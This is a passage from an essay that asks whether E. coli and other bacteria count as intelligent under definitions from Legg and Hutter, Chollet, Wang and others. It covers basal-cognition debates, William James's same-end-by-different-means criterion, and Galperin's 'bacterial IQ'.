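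A harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues is a person whose goals, such as sorting pebbles, have nothing to do with staying alive. They reply that norms can also come from other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits and ways of life. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a development from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. The reply seems right about the pebble-sorter, whose routine probably sustains itself. But counting more kinds of self-sustaining pattern as sources of norms weakens the link between goals and survival.

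Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, takes a position between crediting cells with minds and denying that they have goals. He argues that a simple organism can direct itself at something without representing it, but only if that thing exists. Someone who walks to a café that closed last year needs a representation of it, because the café is no longer there. A bacterium can climb a gradient of aspartate but can't pursue aspartate that isn't there. Schlicht also objects to treating everything alive as cognitive, because cognitive science would then have the same subject matter as biology, and artificial intelligence might be impossible by definition.

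One can reasonably argue that a bacterium has goals of its own and a thermostat doesn't, but this wouldn't show that the bacterium is more intelligent. A machine with no goals of its own could still achieve whatever goals people gave it, and Legg and Hutter's score measures that ability.

### Where does the cell end?

In the earlier example with four environments, the repeat-or-switch rule scored 0.1844 and the learner with a two-step memory scored 0.2063. A swimming bacterium follows something like the repeat-or-switch rule: it keeps going when conditions improve and otherwise tries a new direction. But the rule responds to any reward. *E. coli* responds only to the chemicals and conditions that its receptors detect, so it will do no better than chance if the reward for the right action is a beep.

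Suppose, then, that the cell responds only to certain chemicals. It earns 0.5 where one action pays, 0.5 where alternating pays, 0.9 where climbing a gradient pays, and nothing at chess. Its score is

$$\frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{0.5}{16} + \frac{0.9}{32} + \frac{0}{4096} \approx 0.1219$$

Random action scored 0.0969, so the cell's one skill raises its score modestly. The cell also scores higher than the chess specialist, which scored 0.0971. With equal weights, the cell would average 0.475 and the chess specialist 0.525, so their ranking depends on the weights.

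The choice between 0.1844 and 0.1219 depends on whether the receptors belong to the agent or to its environment. Legg and Hutter count whatever turns the state of the world into a reward as part of the environment. In *E. coli* the receptors do this by turning a rise in aspartate into a signal to keep going. If they are part of the environment, the agent is only what remains, mainly the signalling proteins and the motors, which would respond in the same way to any signal that reached them. Biologists have engineered *E. coli* to swim toward chemicals it normally ignores. On this view the cell follows a general rule and deserves something like 0.1844. If the receptors are part of the agent, the cell comes with a short list of goals and deserves about 0.1219.

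Putting the receptors in the environment makes some sense, because we do much the same with dogs. A trainer takes a dog's liking for treats as given and uses them to reward whatever she wants the dog to do. Perhaps we could train a bacterium with aspartate. If we raise the concentration whenever the cell swims left, it will swim left more, because it will respond as if it were climbing a gradient.

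But suppose we add aspartate whenever the cell *tumbles*. A dog that got a treat for every roll would roll more often. The bacterium would tumble less, because a rise in aspartate always makes it keep running. So it repeats rewarded actions only if we count directions of travel as its actions, and 0.1844 is too high even if the receptors are part of the environment.

Barandiaran and colleagues draw the boundary by treating a system as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and supports at least one other. By this criterion the receptors belong to the cell, because the cell has to make them and they help it find the food it needs to make everything else.

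In a footnote, however, they say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest of the agent, acts as an external constraint. *E. coli*'s aspartate receptors look like such a subsystem, since they respond to a useless relative of aspartate as if it were food. Another of its receptors, Aer, better fits the footnote's criterion for being part of the agent, because it responds to changes in the cell's own energy production. If we take the footnote strictly, the boundary of the agent might run between two types of receptor in the same cluster.

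For scoring, it seems better to count all the receptors as part of the cell. When an engineer installs a new receptor, the cell gets a new goal and a way of detecting progress toward it, and the engineer deserves the credit for both. The cell still couldn't acquire a new goal on its own. The rewards in the example are invented, so the exact scores don't matter much, but the cell ranks above random action and below the two-step learner on either reading.

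### Is a cell a bundle of reflexes?

Scoring a cell by its rewards ignores how the cell works. Its workings matter a great deal to researchers in *basal cognition*, who look for cognitive functions in organisms without nervous systems. One of them, Lyon, starts from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition as the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. Lyon extends it to any organism that uses such mechanisms to survive, thrive and reproduce.

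She then lists eight capacities that well-studied bacteria appear to have in some form: sensing, behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, communication, combining signals, and *valence*, which means assigning a positive or negative value to circumstances. She thinks some bacteria behave in more complex ways than some animals. For example, *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in groups and its cells gather into structures called fruiting bodies, which she thinks is arguably more than most sponges do.

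Lyon's best argument compares cognition with breathing. People first took an interest in respiration because we die if we stop breathing, but biologists didn't define it by the human case. They followed the evidence and found that the same basic chemistry occurs throughout living things. Lyon complains that researchers treat cognition differently, measuring every other species against humans.

This is a fair complaint, but much depends on how broadly she defines her terms. She gives each capacity a broad biological meaning and a narrow human one. In the broad sense, learning is any change in behaviour through experience, and memory is keeping information for any length of time. In the narrow sense, learning includes Pavlovian conditioning, which nobody has convincingly shown in a single bacterium. So "bacteria learn" can be true in the broad sense but unsupported in the narrow one, which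 readers may well assume is meant.

Robinson and colleagues argue mainly against the claim that all cells are conscious, which is stronger than Lyon's claim, but their criticisms also bear on whether cells are cognitive. They are willing to use Shettleworth's definition too, which suggests that their disagreement with Lyon isn't only about words. They say that bacteria often rely on simple two-step pathways, in which a sensor passes a phosphate group to a second protein, which changes the activity of certain genes. Most of these pathways work independently, with no common decision.

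A cell that combines signals from its sensors can tell more situations apart than one that responds to each signal separately. Suppose a cell has ten sensors, each either on or off. If each sensor controls its own response, ten separate rules describe everything the cell does. A house with a thermostat, a smoke alarm and a doorbell works this way, since each device responds to its own sensor and the house does not combine their signals. If the cell's response can depend on the whole combination, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 situations, and each could call for a different response.

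Bacteria sometimes combine signals, so their behavior is more than a set of reflexes, though perhaps not much more. Robinson and colleagues grant that chemotaxis looks more like decision-making, since a cell can pick a direction when chemicals pull it different ways. They add that bacteria adjust how much effort they put into swimming to how much they are likely to gain from it. *E. coli* also combines signals when it makes its lactose proteins, producing large amounts only if lactose is present *and* glucose is scarce.

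Robinson and colleagues also argue that a bacterium makes no real choice, because its current state determines what it does. By that reasoning, Deep Blue made no real choices either, because its state determined its moves, and people may not make any, because their brains may well determine what they do. Robinson and colleagues' better argument is that evolution has fixed a bacterium's responses in its genome, so an individual's experience can't change the rules by which it responds.

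They also argue persuasively that a shared molecule is weak evidence of a shared ability, because it can do quite different jobs in different organisms. Lyon points out that human memory depends on an enzyme from a family that bacteria also have. But *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims toward GABA, a chemical that carries signals in our brains, and this has nothing to do with nerves. The bacterium infects plant roots, which release GABA.

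### The same end by different means

The biologist Michael Levin takes up the psychologist William James's idea that the mark of intelligence is reaching the same end by different means. He isn't much concerned with whether an organism has neurons. James compared Romeo, who finds a way round or over a wall built between him and Juliet, with iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet.

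A bacterium is better at getting round obstacles than William James's iron filings, but worse than his Romeo. When it meets an obstacle, it eventually tumbles and swims off in a new direction, so it will get round a small one by luck. In a deep U-shaped trap with food beyond the closed end, it is likely to stay near that end, because the way out leads down the food gradient and it can't move away from the food in order to reach it. Reid's slime moulds could escape from such a trap as long as they could recognise their own trail.

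Levin extends James's idea beyond ordinary space to other kinds of space that he thinks cells move through, such as the possible patterns of gene activity or the possible shapes of a body. A bacterium that runs out of glucose might swim to a better place, or it might stay put and turn on the genes for using another sugar. Both are ways of getting energy, so on Levin's view the cell has some competence in two kinds of space.

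This is a useful way to compare very different organisms, and it measures flexibility rather than success alone. But it has some of the same problems. To say that two responses serve the same end, we first have to say what the end is, and a bacterium's end could be energy, growth or simply more aspartate. Kinds of space are also no easier to count than environments, because we can join and split them just as freely.

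### An IQ for bacteria

The microbiologist Michael Galperin proposed a "bacterial IQ" to compare bacteria with each other. Lyon describes it as a formula based on genome size and the proportion of the genome that codes for signalling proteins. Galperin also proposed a rough measure of whether a species is an "extrovert" or an "introvert", based on how many of its signalling systems are in contact with the outside.

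Galperin's measure has to account for genome size because a bacterium with more genes tends to have more of every kind. Bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells, where conditions hardly change, tend to have few signalling proteins, while those that live in soil or water tend to have many. The measure is therefore related to breadth of environments, since a cell that meets varied conditions needs to detect more of them.

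But Galperin's "IQ" is based on a count of signalling proteins, which doesn't show how well a cell uses them. If most pathways work independently, a species with twice as many might simply have twice as many reflexes. The count also doesn't show whether the cell combines signals, as *E. coli* does with lactose and glucose. And we can't use it to compare a bacterium with a dog, because much of a dog's ability to deal with new conditions comes from how its neurons connect. Like human IQ, Galperin's measure ranks members of a group against one another rather than measuring an absolute amount.

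### Verdicts by definition

Wang's definition contrasts intelligence with instinct, so it excludes bacteria more firmly than Legg and Hutter's does. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which develops the definition, classifies even many simple animals as instinctive.

To test whether a system is adaptive, *A General Theory of Intelligence* also recommends asking whether it would achieve its goal if the future resembled its past experience. Suppose a bacterium swims up a gradient of aspartate ten times and finds a nonlethal dose of poison at the top each time. An adaptive system would stop climbing. As far as anyone has shown, the bacterium will climb again unless it can detect the poison directly. It works with insufficient knowledge, but experience doesn't change its behavior.

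Chollet's definition gives a similar result. A newly divided *E. coli* can already climb a gradient about as well as it ever will, so it inherited this skill rather than acquiring it.

Bacteria are even further from being able to choose goals. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, distinguishes goals that necessity imposes, such as survival, from goals that a system takes up as opportunities or defines for itself. A bacterium has goals of the first kind. It also has inherited priorities, such as using glucose before lactose, but it isn't foolish for failing to reconsider them, because it can't. The pebble-sorter can ask himself whether pebbles are worth forty years, so we can criticise him for not asking.

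The table shows whether one *E. coli* cell counts as intelligent under each definition, and whether a lineage of them does, if we are willing to treat a lineage as an agent.

| Intelligence as | One cell | A lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Legg and Hutter) | A little: better than random action, worse than a simple learner with a memory | More, because selection can fit its members to new habitats |
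| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | None shown | Very low: it acquires new responses, but only through many generations of trial and error |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | None shown: it has little information, but its rules don't change with experience | None: Wang excludes adaptation through natural selection |
| Survival (Bruiger) | Intelligent, like everything alive | Intelligent, and outstanding if numbers count |
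| Choosing good final goals | None: it inherits its goals and can't revise them | None: selection changes what its members pursue, but no one chooses |
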